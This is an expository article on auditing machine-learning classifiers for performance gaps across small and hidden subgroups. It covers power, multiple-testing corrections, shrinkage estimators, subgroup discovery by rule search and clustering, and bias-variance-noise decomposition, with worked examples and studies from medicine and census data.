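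Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (*KAISEN*, 2026) point out that an audit gives the same clean result whether there is no disparity or the group is too small for the test to detect one. They audited models for 16 diseases on synthetic patients divided by 15 attributes, such as income and insurance. Across attributes, the number of diseases with a significant gap had a correlation of 0.56 with the size of the gap, and 0.78 with the gap divided by the smallest one the test could detect for that attribute. Whether an audit finds a significant gap therefore depends partly on whether the groups have enough members to test.

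To obtain evidence of equal treatment, the auditor has to start from the opposite assumption, that the minority's missed-case rate is at least, say, 5 percentage points higher, and test whether the data rule it out. Singh and colleagues suggest that developers who audit their own models may prefer this version of the test. By their formula, if both true rates are 10%, the auditor needs about 565 positives from each group for an 80% chance of ruling out such a gap, and 40 would almost never be enough.

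Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, call the two starting points the optimist's and the pessimist's. Both set a minimum level of performance that every group should receive. The optimist accepts the classifier unless the data show that some group falls below the minimum, and the pessimist accepts it only if the data show that every group is above it. In the worked audit, the classifier caught 60% of the sick people in the minority group. Using the paper's 90% interval, the optimist would accept the classifier for any minimum up to 73%, and the pessimist only for a minimum up to 47%. If the classifier had caught 3 of 5 sick people, also 60%, these limits would be 96% and 24%.

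So the optimist's rule can reward a developer for not testing small groups. Himmelreich and colleagues looked for this effect in standard datasets by training and testing models on growing amounts of data from the group that determined the result. As they added data, the optimist's measure tended to rise along with the models' accuracy. However, a developer who has finished training and is deciding only how many people to test still has an incentive not to test small groups.

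### Many subgroups and the unluckiest one

Each yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of possible subgroups and halves their average size. Himmelreich and colleagues calculate that six attributes, including ethnic background (9 categories) and nationality (12 categories), produce 2,592 subgroups, even without age. Herlihy and colleagues' test set of 5,000 diabetes patients included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, and only 6 of those 620 were Hispanic. The researchers divided the patients into 32 subgroups, using four racial or ethnic categories, four age bands and two sexes, and nearly half of the subgroups had fewer than 25 members.

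An auditor who looks at the worst of many small subgroups will usually see a high error rate, even if the classifier works equally well for all of them. Suppose each of 32 subgroups has 20 positives in the test set and a true missed-case rate of 20%. On average, the classifier will miss 8 of the 20 positives (40%) in the subgroup with the worst result and about 1 of 20 in the subgroup with the best. If the auditor tested the worst subgroup again on new people, the measured rate would average 20%.

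Significance tests have the same problem. If the auditor runs 32 independent tests at the 5% level and there are no real differences, the chance of at least one false finding is $1-0.95^{32}$, or about 81%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here 0.05/32, or about 0.16%, which keeps the chance of any false finding below 5%. The correction also lowers power, so telling 10% from 15% with 80% power would take about 1,400 positives per group instead of 683.

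Sutariya and Petersen use the Holm–Bonferroni method, which gives the same protection but is somewhat less strict. Each test has a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. The method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/32, the next smallest with 0.05/31, and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold.

Running fewer tests also helps. Comparing all 32 subgroups with one another would take 496 tests, but comparing each with a single reference group takes 32. Sutariya and Petersen use a reference group that differs on every attribute, so they would compare women under 25 with people who are neither female nor under 25. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* uses everyone outside the subgroup.

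These corrections do not protect an auditor who looks through the results first and then tests only the subgroup that stands out, a practice Sutariya and Petersen warn against. The auditor can instead use the first test set to identify the most worrying subgroup, then test that subgroup on new cases. Because this is a single test, it needs no correction.

### Merging groups or testing more people

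Auditors often combine groups that are too small to assess into a category such as "other". The combined group has a narrower confidence interval, but that interval is for the average error rate across the groups. If the classifier misses 9 of 90 positives in one group and 5 of 10 in another, the combined miss rate is 14%, which is close to the first group's 10% and hides the second group's 50%. Combining groups makes more sense when the classifier is likely to fail on them in the same way and for the same reason, as with speakers who have closely related accents.

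Leaving small groups out of the audit hides even more. Multiplying each group's gap by its population share before comparing it with a limit has almost the same effect, but is less obvious. This prevents noisy results for small groups from making the classifier fail the audit, but Himmelreich and colleagues object that it also lowers the standard for those groups. With a limit of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population would pass even if the classifier were wrong about every member.

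Testing more of its members is the only remedy that adds information about the group itself. To find them, the auditor may have to search records from several hospitals or years, but patients from another hospital may differ from those on whom the classifier will be used. If the group has few members anywhere, the auditor can only make better use of the existing cases.

### Borrowing strength across groups

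Statisticians can improve an estimate for a small group by combining it with what they know about other groups. In the simplest form, they move each group's measured rate $Z$ towards the overall average $\bar m$:

$$\hat m = \bar m + \frac{v^2}{v^2+\sigma^2/n_+}\,(Z-\bar m)$$

Here $v^2$ is the variance of the true rates between groups, and $\sigma^2/n_+$ is the variance due to chance in a group with $n_+$ positives. Suppose the average missed-case rate is 20%, the true rates typically differ from it by 5 points, and $\sigma^2$ is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the classifier misses 5 of 10 positives in a group, the estimate is only 24%, because a rate measured on 10 positives varies a lot by chance. If it misses 100 of 200, the estimate is 43%.

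Structured regression, the method that Herlihy and colleagues propose, also uses the attributes that subgroups share. It has five steps:

1. Calculate the measured rate $Z_a$ for each subgroup $a$.
2. Describe each subgroup with a list of features $\phi_a$. For the diabetes patients, there was one yes-or-no feature for each of the 32 subgroups and one for each of the ten categories of race, age and sex. Seven more described the patients' condition, such as their average number of earlier hospital stays.
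3. Estimate how much each rate varies by chance. The method assumes a variance of $\sigma^2/n_a$, where $n_a$ is the subgroup's size, and estimates a single $\sigma^2$ from all subgroups together, because an estimate from six people would be unreliable.
4. Find the coefficients $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ that minimise

$$\sum_a \frac{n_a}{\sigma^2}\,(\theta_0+\theta\cdot\phi_a - Z_a)^2 + \lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|$$

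5. Choose the penalty $\lambda$ by cross-validation. This means fitting the model on nine tenths of the test cases, checking its estimates on the remaining tenth, repeating this for each tenth, and keeping the value of $\lambda$ that works best.

The estimate for a subgroup is the fitted value $\theta_0+\theta\cdot\phi_a$. With $\lambda = 0$, every subgroup keeps its measured rate, and with a very large $\lambda$, all subgroups get the same average. For values in between, a feature gets a nonzero coefficient only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. The estimate for the six Hispanic women over 80 can therefore use data from other Hispanic patients, other women and other people over 80. It includes a separate adjustment for the six only if their result differs enough from what those features predict.

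Herlihy and colleagues tested structured regression on a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. They treated the rates among 73,988 hospital admissions as the truth and compared them with estimates from 20 test sets of 5,000 admissions each. Structured regression was much more accurate than the measured rates, especially for subgroups with 25 members or fewer. Two older methods that move rates towards an average did about as well overall, though structured regression tended to be best for these small subgroups. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should and were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones. Narrowing a standard interval by 20% would take about 56% more test cases.

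Pulling estimates towards the average makes them less accurate for groups that really are unusual. In the example above, a group with ten positives and a true missed-case rate of 50% would typically get an estimate of about 24%. In the speech recordings, structured regression moved the highest error rate, for Black men, and the lowest, for white women, towards the average. An auditor should therefore report the measured rate alongside the estimate.

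Even with this method, Herlihy and colleagues could not tell from the diabetes data whether missed-case rates differed between subgroups. Statistical tests found no difference, but the confidence intervals were wide. They attributed the result to small samples rather than to equal performance across subgroups.

### Tests that adapt to group size

The Wald interval is quick to compute and accurate for large groups but can be badly wrong for small ones. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses a Wald test only when there are enough cases. For missed-case rates, this means at least 30 missed positives and at least 30 detected positives both inside the group and outside it. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian test, which combines the data with a prior, a statement of how plausible each possible rate was beforehand.

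By default, the prior treats all possible rates as equally plausible, which amounts to adding one case to each of the four counts. A computer then draws many random pairs of rates that are plausible given the data and calculates the gap for each pair. The middle 95% of those gaps is the interval. The procedure reports a disparity if the interval excludes zero.

The counts in the worked audit are 16 and 24 in the minority and 36 and 324 in the majority. Two are below 30, so the procedure uses the Bayesian test, which gives an interval of about 16 to 46 points for the gap. The Wald interval is almost the same, 14 to 46 points. The choice of test matters much more for tiny groups. In one test set of census data, a subgroup had only two members, both girls under 18. The researchers compared the share of the subgroup that the classifier labelled as high earners with the share among everyone else.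 The Wald interval for the gap was −20.4 to −19.2 points, which seems very precise. The Bayesian interval was −19.0 to +48.8 points.

With two people, however, the prior largely determines the result. When Ferrara and colleagues based the prior on the training data instead, the interval for the same two girls shrank to about −24 to +4 points, or narrower, depending on how much weight they gave the prior. For a subgroup of 210, the prior made almost no difference.

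They also calculated the group size below which no result could show a disadvantage. If a classifier rejects 30% of all applicants, a group of ten needs at least six rejections for a significant finding. If it rejects 90%, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, because a group of 35 that is treated like everyone else still has a $0.9^{35}$, or 2.5%, chance of having every member rejected. The chance is higher for smaller groups. In the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) calls the smallest disparity that a test can detect for a given group size the "resolution limit".

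### Measuring only the disparity beyond chance

A test gives a yes-or-no answer, which makes it hard to compare two classifiers that both have significant gaps. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a measure called the significant excess. It is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the gap's confidence interval, or zero if the interval contains zero. In the worked audit, the observed gap is 30 points, but the significant excess is only about 16 because that is where the Bayesian interval starts. Averaging the significant excess over all subgroups gives a single score for a classifier.

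The researchers also used this idea in a training method, which adds a penalty to the loss for gaps between groups, mainly those larger than chance would explain. They compared it with six other methods on five datasets about income, reoffending, health insurance and credit. Among the methods that at least halved the average significant excess, theirs had the lowest prediction error on every dataset, though the advantage was negligible on a German credit dataset (a log loss of 0.5349, compared with 0.5358 for the next best).

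Results on that dataset show why the researchers wanted to ignore gaps that could be due to chance. It has only 1,000 applicants, and with ordinary training, of about 31 subgroups, an average of 0.3 had a significant gap. When the researchers removed the significance threshold, so that the penalty also applied to gaps that could be due to chance, the log loss at one penalty strength rose from about 0.53 to 0.69, which is about what a model would get by giving everyone a 50% probability. With the threshold in place, the same penalty strength left the log loss at about 0.53.

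A simulation shows that the threshold can miss real gaps between groups. The researchers gave some groups a true missed-case rate of 30%, compared with 15% for a large reference group, and varied the number of positives.

| Positives in the group | Runs in which the gap was significant |
|---|---|
| 5 | about 9% |
| 30 | about 52% |
| 120 | about 95% |

In a related simulation, about 7% of groups with no real gap also showed a statistically significant one. Among groups with five positives, those with double the missed-case rate were therefore hardly more likely to show a significant gap than those with no real difference.

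The researchers acknowledge that a real disparity in a small group can remain uncertified, meaning that its confidence interval contains zero. Their training method then applies only a small part of the correction that would reduce the disparity. They advise auditors to call such a group unresolved and to publish its measured gap, confidence interval and number of cases, along with the smallest gap the test could have detected. If there is reason to suspect harm in a group too small to test, they recommend other evidence, such as which features the classifier uses, how those features relate to group membership, and how the organisation makes its decisions in practice.

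## Finding affected groups that nobody listed

The methods for small groups help only with groups that the auditor has already listed. The people a classifier works poorly for may share a scanner, a dialect or an illness that nobody recorded, or a combination of attributes that nobody tested. According to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, the subgroup analyses that companies submit to US regulators usually cover demographics, scanning conditions and types of disease. Most of these analyses require the developer to know beforehand which groups matter.

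### Groups hidden in combinations

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier mostly on scans from a maternity clinic and a prostate clinic. The sample has as many women as men and as many younger people as older ones, but hardly any older women or younger men. The table gives the errors on a test set of 2,000 people.

| | Under 50 | 50 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10 of 500 (2%) | 90 of 500 (18%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
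| Men | 90 of 500 (18%) | 10 of 500 (2%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Everyone | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 200 of 2,000 (10%) |

Both sexes and both age bands have an error of 10%, but two of the four combinations have an error of 18%.

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme example, a classifier that labels all black men and white women positive and everyone else negative. If race and sex are unrelated and evenly split, half of each race and half of each sex get a positive label, even though every black man gets one and no black woman does. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes experiments from 2019 in which models that met a fairness requirement for single attributes often violated it for combinations of attributes.

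### Searching over simple rules

The most direct method is to try the combinations:

1. List the recorded attributes and decide on a form of rule, such as up to two attributes joined by "and".
2. Find the test cases that match each rule and count the errors.
3. Rank the subgroups by how far their error rates are from the overall rate, taking size into account.
4. Test the top-ranked subgroups on new cases.

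Kearns and colleagues rank subgroups by the product $\alpha_g\beta_g$. For false alarms, $\alpha_g$ is the fraction of the population that is in subgroup $g$ and truly negative, and $\beta_g$ is the difference between the subgroup's false-alarm rate and the overall one. If we use the error rate and the subgroup's full population share instead, older women in the table score 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.02, while women as a whole score zero. The weighting keeps tiny subgroups with bad results due to chance from topping the list, but it also gives a low rank to small subgroups with severe problems. Himmelreich and colleagues raised this objection to weighted limits.

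A rule can require, exclude or ignore each yes-or-no attribute, so 18 attributes give about 387 million rules. Kearns and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can quickly find the worst subgroup in every dataset, even with rules this simple. But they proved that the search is equivalent to a standard learning problem, so auditors can use ordinary learning algorithms that work well in practice. To look for excess false alarms, the auditor trains a simple model on only the truly negative cases to predict, from the attributes, which ones the classifier labels positive. If the model does better than chance, its predictions pick out a subgroup with an unusual false-alarm rate.

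*A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) compares an exhaustive search with a faster one. Both were used to audit a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate, using 60,998 hospital stays and 91 attributes, most of them illnesses. The model's area under the ROC curve was 0.986 across all patients. The exhaustive search, run with an existing program called Slice Finder, tried all 34,716 rules with one or two attributes and flagged 748 subgroups, many of which contained largely the same patients.

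Their own method, AFISP, first estimates each patient's expected loss from the attributes and selects the tenth of patients with the highest estimates. It then looks for short rules that describe those patients, and tests the resulting subgroups. It found 13 subgroups, all among the 748. The classifier did worst on 562 patients with anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease, where its area was 0.81. Nine of the 13 rules combined two or more attributes, so auditing one attribute at a time would have missed those subgroups. In 50 simulations with one planted subgroup, Slice Finder found it about 95% of the time and AFISP found it 83% of the time.

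### Recorded attributes that nobody thought to compare

Datasets often include technical details that auditors overlook. G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, ranks recorded attributes by how easily a classifier could use them as a shortcut. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives the example of a cancer clinic that often photographs tumours next to a ruler. A classifier trained on the clinic's photographs could learn to associate rulers with cancer.

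Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, describe two scores that the tool calculates before anyone trains the classifier. The utility of an attribute $A$ is how much it reduces uncertainty about the label $Y$:

$$I(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid A)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Detectability is how well a model can infer the attribute from the image or record itself. An attribute that scores high on both could serve as a shortcut.

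In 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, the year and the height and width of the image had the highest combined scores, probably because they indicate which camera or clinic the image came from. An auditor could also compare groups defined by these attributes. Skin colour had a utility of zero, but the classifier could still work badly on dark skin. G-AUDIT does not measure errors, and a group with few examples can have a high error rate even if membership gives no information about the label. The tool also cannot find a group whose defining attribute is missing from the records.

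### Training a second model to predict the errors

An auditor without group labels can train a second model to find where the classifier goes wrong. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, use these steps:

1. Take labelled cases that were not in the training sample.
2. For each case, subtract the true label, 0 or 1, from the probability that the classifier predicted. The result, called the residual, is negative if the prediction was too low and positive if it was too high.
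3. Train a simple model, such as a small decision tree, to predict the residual from the features.
4. Check on fresh cases whether the predicted residuals still match the actual ones. If they do, the classifier's predictions are systematically too high or too low for people whom the features can identify.

A classifier is multiaccurate if every function $c$ in a chosen family satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[c(x)\,(f(x)-y)\bigr] \le \alpha$$

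where $f(x)$ is the predicted probability and $\alpha$ is the tolerance. If $c$ is 1 for members of a subgroup and 0 for everyone else, the left side is the subgroup's population share multiplied by its average residual.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that shows why the second model should predict residuals instead of errors. An algorithm forecasts an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and a 20% chance in another. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. If a forecast above 50% counts as a prediction of rain, the missed-case rate is 0% in the first city and 100% in the second. But the average residual is zero in both, and nobody could have told the wet days from the dry ones in advance. Because these errors are irreducible, an audit of residuals correctly doesn't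 flag them.

Residuals can also cancel out. Suppose everyone in a subgroup has a true risk of 40%, but the classifier gives half of them 20% and the other half 60%. The average residual is zero although every prediction is wrong. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter standard, multicalibration, which compares only people in the subgroup $S$ who received the same prediction $v$:

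$$\bigl|\,v - \Pr(y=1 \mid x\in S,\ f(x)=v)\,\bigr| \le \alpha$$

This check would detect both halves of the example. It also needs more test cases, because it divides each subgroup by prediction.

If an auditor finds, once outcomes are known, some people who did better than predicted, the developer may have neglected them, or they may just have been lucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require accuracy only for subgroups that a computation of limited complexity, such as a short rule or a small decision tree, could have picked out from the data beforehand.

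Kim and colleagues tested the second-model audit on a classifier that labels faces as female or male. They had trained it on more than 200,000 celebrity portraits, and it was 98.4% accurate on other portraits from the same collection. On 415 of the parliamentary photographs from *Gender Shades*, its error rate was 39.8% for darker-skinned women and 0% for lighter-skinned men. They trained the second model on the other 855 photographs, without labels for skin type. The three test photographs with the largest predicted residuals all showed women, both black and white. After the researchers used these predictions to adjust the classifier and repeated the audit, the top photographs all showed darker-skinned women. A few photographs are weak evidence, but the adjustments also cut the error rate for darker-skinned women to 12.5%, so the second model had probably identified the right group.

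The method needs labelled cases from the affected group and features that help identify its members. A very flexible second model can fit chance patterns in a small audit set, so Kim and colleagues use fresh cases in each round.

### Clustering similar cases

For images and sound, auditors can also look for groups of similar cases. The usual steps are:

1. Run each test case through a neural network and record its internal representation, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for similar cases.
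2. Use a clustering algorithm to divide the cases into groups with similar representations.
3. Calculate the error rate in each cluster and rank the clusters.
4. Look at the worst clusters and work out what their members have in common.

The auditor doesn't need group labels, but does need the correct label for each case to count errors, and must choose the number of clusters. Too few clusters hide a small group inside a larger one, while too many leave each cluster with too few cases to test.

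The representation can come from the classifier, but training may have removed details the classifier does not need for its task. Kim and colleagues got slightly better results on the parliamentary photographs with a general-purpose encoding than with the classifier's own layers, though the differences in error for darker-skinned women were only about one to four people.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses representations from networks trained to match images or other data with text. It clusters cases by representation, true label and the classifier's prediction, then describes each cluster with the phrase whose representation fits it best. In tests on 1,235 combinations of a dataset and a model, each with a known weak group such as a rare subclass, it found 36% of the groups, while earlier methods found at most 23%. It produced the group's exact name in 35% of the tests.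 An audit that finds no cluster with poor performance is therefore weak evidence that the classifier works well for every group.

Later methods differ in how they use the classifier's output. *AIA²* (2026) also clusters on both content and predictions, because clustering on content alone leaves out the model's behavior and clustering on predictions alone groups unrelated cases. *CB-SLICE* (2026) clusters only the errors. It usually found known weak groups better than earlier methods in tests, but it works only with models that first predict human-readable concepts and then use those to choose a label. To find a cluster's error rate, the auditor also has to count the similar cases that the classifier got right, since 30 errors could come from 40 similar cases or from 4,000.

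### Discovering and confirming on different data

A wide enough search will always find a subgroup for which an imperfect classifier does badly. Kearns and colleagues point out that any such classifier is wrong about every member of one subgroup, the people it misclassified. Limiting the search to subgroups defined by simple rules reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because when many subgroups are tested, some will look bad by chance. If a model worked equally well for all 34,716 of Slice Finder's candidate subgroups, tests at the 5% level would still flag about 1,700 of them.

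The safeguard is to discover subgroups on one part of the data and confirm them on another:

1. Divide the test cases at random, keeping all of a person's records in the same part.
2. Search the first part as widely as necessary.
3. Choose a few candidates and fix the exact procedure that decides who belongs to each.
4. Apply the procedure to the second part and measure the error rates there.

The correction for multiple tests then depends only on the number of candidates. With five candidates, the Bonferroni threshold is 1%, compared with 0.00014% for all 34,716. But each half of the data contains fewer cases, so a subgroup that makes up 2% of 2,000 test cases has only about 20 members in each half.

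Subbaswamy and colleagues corrected for multiple tests, but they used the same hospital stays to find the subgroups and to test them. They reported that all 13 subgroups fell significantly short of 0.944, the result of a simpler model, but the 95% confidence interval for one subgroup ran from 0.90 to 0.95, which includes 0.944. The largest gaps are too wide for reusing the stays to matter much, but the smaller ones need to be confirmed on new patients.

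Neither step can reveal a group that is absent from the test data, such as patients with HIV in an example from Subbaswamy and colleagues.

### Fifteen clusters of chest X-rays

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* tested clustering on 223,228 chest X-rays from CheXpert Plus, a dataset with unusually detailed records. The researchers trained a network on 178,684 images to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. They used another 22,263 to find the clusters and the remaining 22,281 to test them.

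They adapted Domino, combining the classifier's scores with representations from CLIP, a general model trained on images and captions. They left out the true labels so that the algorithm could not simply group the errors together. They assigned each test image to one of 15 clusters and compared each cluster with all the other images, using a Bonferroni correction. The table compares the clusters with groups defined by recorded attributes such as sex, age, race and the direction of the X-ray. Sensitivity is one minus the missed-case rate.

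| | Discovered clusters | Groups from recorded attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Images per group | 223 to 4,354 | 711 to 18,894 |
| Base rate | 8% to 61% | 10% to 24% |
| Accuracy | 0.61 to 0.92 | 0.80 to 0.94 |
| Sensitivity | 0.10 to 0.98 | 0.39 to 0.60 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.67 to 0.89 | 0.82 to 0.88 |
| Groups with a significant accuracy gap | 11 of 15 | 8 of 17 |
| Groups with a significant sensitivity gap | 7 of 15 | 6 of 17 |

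Differences in base rate alone could explain most of the range in accuracy between clusters. Across all the test images, the classifier had a sensitivity of 0.47 and a false-alarm rate of 6%. If it had these rates in every cluster, its accuracy would be about 0.90 in a cluster with a base rate of 8% and 0.65 in one with a base rate of 61%.

The researchers therefore also compared sensitivity, false-alarm rates and the area under the ROC curve, which do not depend directly on the base rate. Sensitivity differed significantly in seven clusters and the false-alarm rate in ten, so they concluded that base rates could not account for all the gaps. The area under the curve differed significantly in only one cluster, A5, so many of the gaps may come from where the threshold falls in each group, as in Sutariya and Petersen's audit.

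The way the researchers formed the clusters could also explain this result. The algorithm used the classifier's scores, so it could group images with high scores together. It did so in A5, where the classifier labelled nearly everyone positive. Labelling nearly everyone positive guarantees high sensitivity and a high false-alarm rate, both 98% here. The cluster's accuracy of 61% is close to the share of all the classifier's positive predictions that were correct, which is about 58% when calculated from the overall rates. A narrow range of scores also tends to lower the area under the curve. The most extreme cluster is therefore poor evidence of a hidden group of patients.

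Other clusters are more informative. A0 contained more men and more patients with a high body mass index than the rest of the data, and the classifier detected only 10% of the enlarged hearts in it, plus or minus about 10 percentage points. A10 contained many patients with pacemakers. After the researchers retrained the classifier to do better on A10, its balanced accuracy on images with known pacemaker labels rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and the share of healthy patients correctly labelled. Only 200 images had known pacemaker labels, so the improvement could be due to chance.

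The researchers also tested the method by adding a bright line, a hospital tag, both or neither to each image. The marks appeared more often on training images of sick patients. Clustering separated all four combinations without any information about the marks, and revealed accuracy gaps that did not show up in an audit of one mark alone. The researchers deliberately made the marks strong clues, so real groups are likely to be harder to separate.

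### Naming what a cluster has in common

A cluster is only a set of cases with similar numbers, and *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that clusters often do not correspond to concepts people understand. To describe the X-ray clusters, the researchers compared how common each recorded attribute was inside and outside each cluster. The direction of the X-ray and the medical devices visible in the image explained more than patients' demographics did. But seven of the 15 descriptions included the word "unknown", and two clusters, A4 and A14, had the same description, "support devices, unknown", even though their sensitivities were 0.39 and 0.15.

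The descriptions also depend on the representation. When the researchers replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical images and text, the performance gaps were similar, but four clusters were associated with lung disease, compared with none before. One new cluster consisted mainly of older patients, and the classifier detected only 17% of the enlarged hearts in it.

People can easily give a cluster the wrong name. In the experiments in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), different users formed different hypotheses about the same cluster. Even when a description matched most of the images in a cluster, the model did not necessarily do badly across all the images that fit it. For example, a cluster of outdoor photographs might have a high error rate only because many of them were taken at dusk. An auditor should treat a name as a hypothesis, collect new cases that fit it, and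 measure the error rate on those.

A cluster can be useful even if nobody can name it. The X-ray researchers suggest assigning new patients to the existing clusters and sending those in a cluster with a confirmed high error rate to a specialist, who can also look for a feature they share that is missing from the records.

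## Testing whether the training sample is the cause

When a classifier makes more errors for a minority group, the group's small share of the training data is an obvious possible cause. In CheXpert, for example, men make up 65.6% of the data, and *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) links this to a network's higher area under the ROC curve for men (0.853, compared with 0.798 for women). But the same gap could arise if women's X-rays were harder to read or more often had wrong labels. To distinguish between these explanations, a developer has to change the training sample and see whether the errors change with it.

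### Splitting the gap into bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split the gap between two groups into parts that call for different remedies. Imagine training the same algorithm on many random samples of the same size. For a person with given features in a given group, there are three guesses to compare:

- the optimal guess, which is the most common true label among members of the group with those features;
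- the main guess, which is the one that most of the trained classifiers make;
- the guess of a single classifier.

Noise is how often the optimal guess is wrong. Bias is 1 if the main guess differs from the optimal one and 0 if it does not. Variance is how often a single classifier departs from the main guess. Averaging each over the members of a group gives $N$, $B$ and $V$, and the gap between the minority (0) and the majority (1) is

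$$\Gamma = \bigl|(N_0-N_1)+(B_0-B_1)+(V_0-V_1)\bigr|$$

The averages need weights because variance can reduce error. Where the main guess is wrong, a classifier that departs from it is right, so variance there gets a negative weight. The formula also works for missed cases alone or false alarms alone.

Noise is irreducible error, and variance is estimation error. Bias includes shared-rule error, but also systematic mistakes that come from small samples, such as a tendency to label uncertain cases negative.

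In the last blood-test example, a marker helps to identify minority members. Training on a sample of 1,000 people produces the wrong cut-off for people with the marker in 7% of samples.

| | Minority | Majority | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Bias | 4% | 1% | 3 points |
| Variance | 1.1% | −0.1% | 1.2 points |
| Expected error | 5.1% | 0.9% | 4.2 points |

The minority's bias comes from members without the marker, to whom the classifier applies the majority's cut-off. Its variance comes from the 16% of members who have the marker and score between 0.5 and 0.7. The classifier mislabels these members in 7% of samples. A larger sample with the same mix would remove the variance but leave a gap of 3 points.

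Chen and colleagues recommend a more flexible model if the groups differ in bias, more examples if they differ in variance, and more features if they differ in noise. They also proved that when noise differs, no classifier can make the groups' errors equal without new features or extra bias or variance. Methods that force the errors to be equal may therefore make the classifier worse than necessary for one group.

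A developer can estimate variance by retraining on resampled data. Noise is much harder to estimate because that would require many people with identical features, and in a dataset with dozens of features, almost nobody matches anyone else on all of them. Without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee how close its estimate is. In US census data, one method estimated the noise in predicting high income at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. Another estimated it at below 4% for men and below 3% for women. These estimates are incompatible, although both have a higher upper limit for men.

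### Four experiments

A developer can learn more by changing the training sample and measuring how each group's error responds. The table shows what should happen to the minority group's error if one cause dominates.

| Experiment | Shared-rule error | Estimation error | Irreducible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger samples, same mix | Levels off at a high rate | Keeps falling | Levels off at a high rate |
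| Same total, larger minority share | Falls, perhaps suddenly | Falls | Stays the same |
| Majority cut to the minority's size | Falls | Stays the same or rises | Stays the same |
| Minority examples only | Falls | Stays the same or rises | Stays the same |

Each setting needs several random samples because results vary between training runs. All the models need the same test set. Wrong labels in the test set can look like irreducible error in all four experiments.

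### Learning curves for each group

A learning curve shows how error changes as the training sample grows. The developer trains on random samples of increasing size $n$, keeps the mix constant, and plots a separate curve for each group. Chen and colleagues fit curves of the form

$$e_g(n) = k_g\,n^{-r_g} + \delta_g$$

where $k_g$ and $r_g$ describe how large the removable error is and how fast it shrinks, and $\delta_g$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data.

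Suppose the minority's error is 30% with 1,000 examples, 22% with 4,000 and 18% with 16,000, while the majority's stays at 10%. The minority's error fell by 8 points and then by 4. If the drop keeps halving with each quadrupling of the sample, the error will level off at 14%, so half of the current 8-point gap is estimation error. But if chance had made the last measurement 19% instead of 18%, the same calculation would give a final level of about 17%. Small measurement errors can greatly change the projection, as the supplement to *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* illustrates with artificial data.

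The census data contained 32,561 people, a third of them women. The classifier's overall error rate was 8.5 percentage points (±6.9) lower for women than for men, even though women were the smaller group. But it missed a larger share of high-earning women (44.8%) than of high-earning men (38.8%). These missed cases added little to the overall error rate for women because only about 10% of women had high incomes, compared with 30% of men. The margins of error for the two missed-case rates overlapped, so the 6-point difference could be due to chance.

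Increasing the training sample from 1,000 to 10,000 cut the gap in missed cases by 40%. Chen and colleagues projected that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 4 points in missed cases and 8 points in false alarms. The measured gap in false alarms was already about 8 points, so more data with the same mix would probably not narrow it.

Chen and colleagues then looked for people the classifier might have misclassified because of missing features. Among high earners in executive or managerial jobs, the classifier missed 41.2% of women and 15.7% of men. In other jobs the rates were much closer, at 54.3% for women and 46.1% for men. They suggested that more detailed categories of managerial work might help.

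In a second case, they used clinical notes on 25,879 intensive-care patients to predict who would die in hospital. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate although they made up only 3% of the sample, compared with 71% for White patients. Patients recorded as "other", who made up about 15%, had the highest. Hispanic and Black patients had very different error rates although their death rates were similar, at 10.3% and 10.9%. Larger training samples reduced the error for every group and narrowed some of the gaps. Among cancer patients, however, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across the groups, and the learning curves suggested that more examples would not help. The researchers recommended adding features such as laboratory results.

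The third case was a model that predicted the star rating of a book from the text of its review. Only 18% of the 13,244 reviews were of books by women. The mean squared error was 0.358 for those reviews and 0.224 for reviews of books by men. The learning curves projected that both errors would fall to about 0.001 with unlimited data, which would close the gap. But an error that low would mean that ratings can be predicted almost perfectly from the text of reviews, which is hard to believe.

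A more direct test supports the conclusion that the sample mattered. Chen and colleagues kept 1,939 reviews of men's books in the training set and increased the number of reviews of women's books from a tenth of that number to an equal number. The error for women's books fell far below both the error for men's books and the best result from the full dataset, which had about as many reviews of women's books but many more of men's. The improvement over that result therefore probably came from using fewer reviews of men's books, which would indicate shared-rule error, or from using a different type of model.

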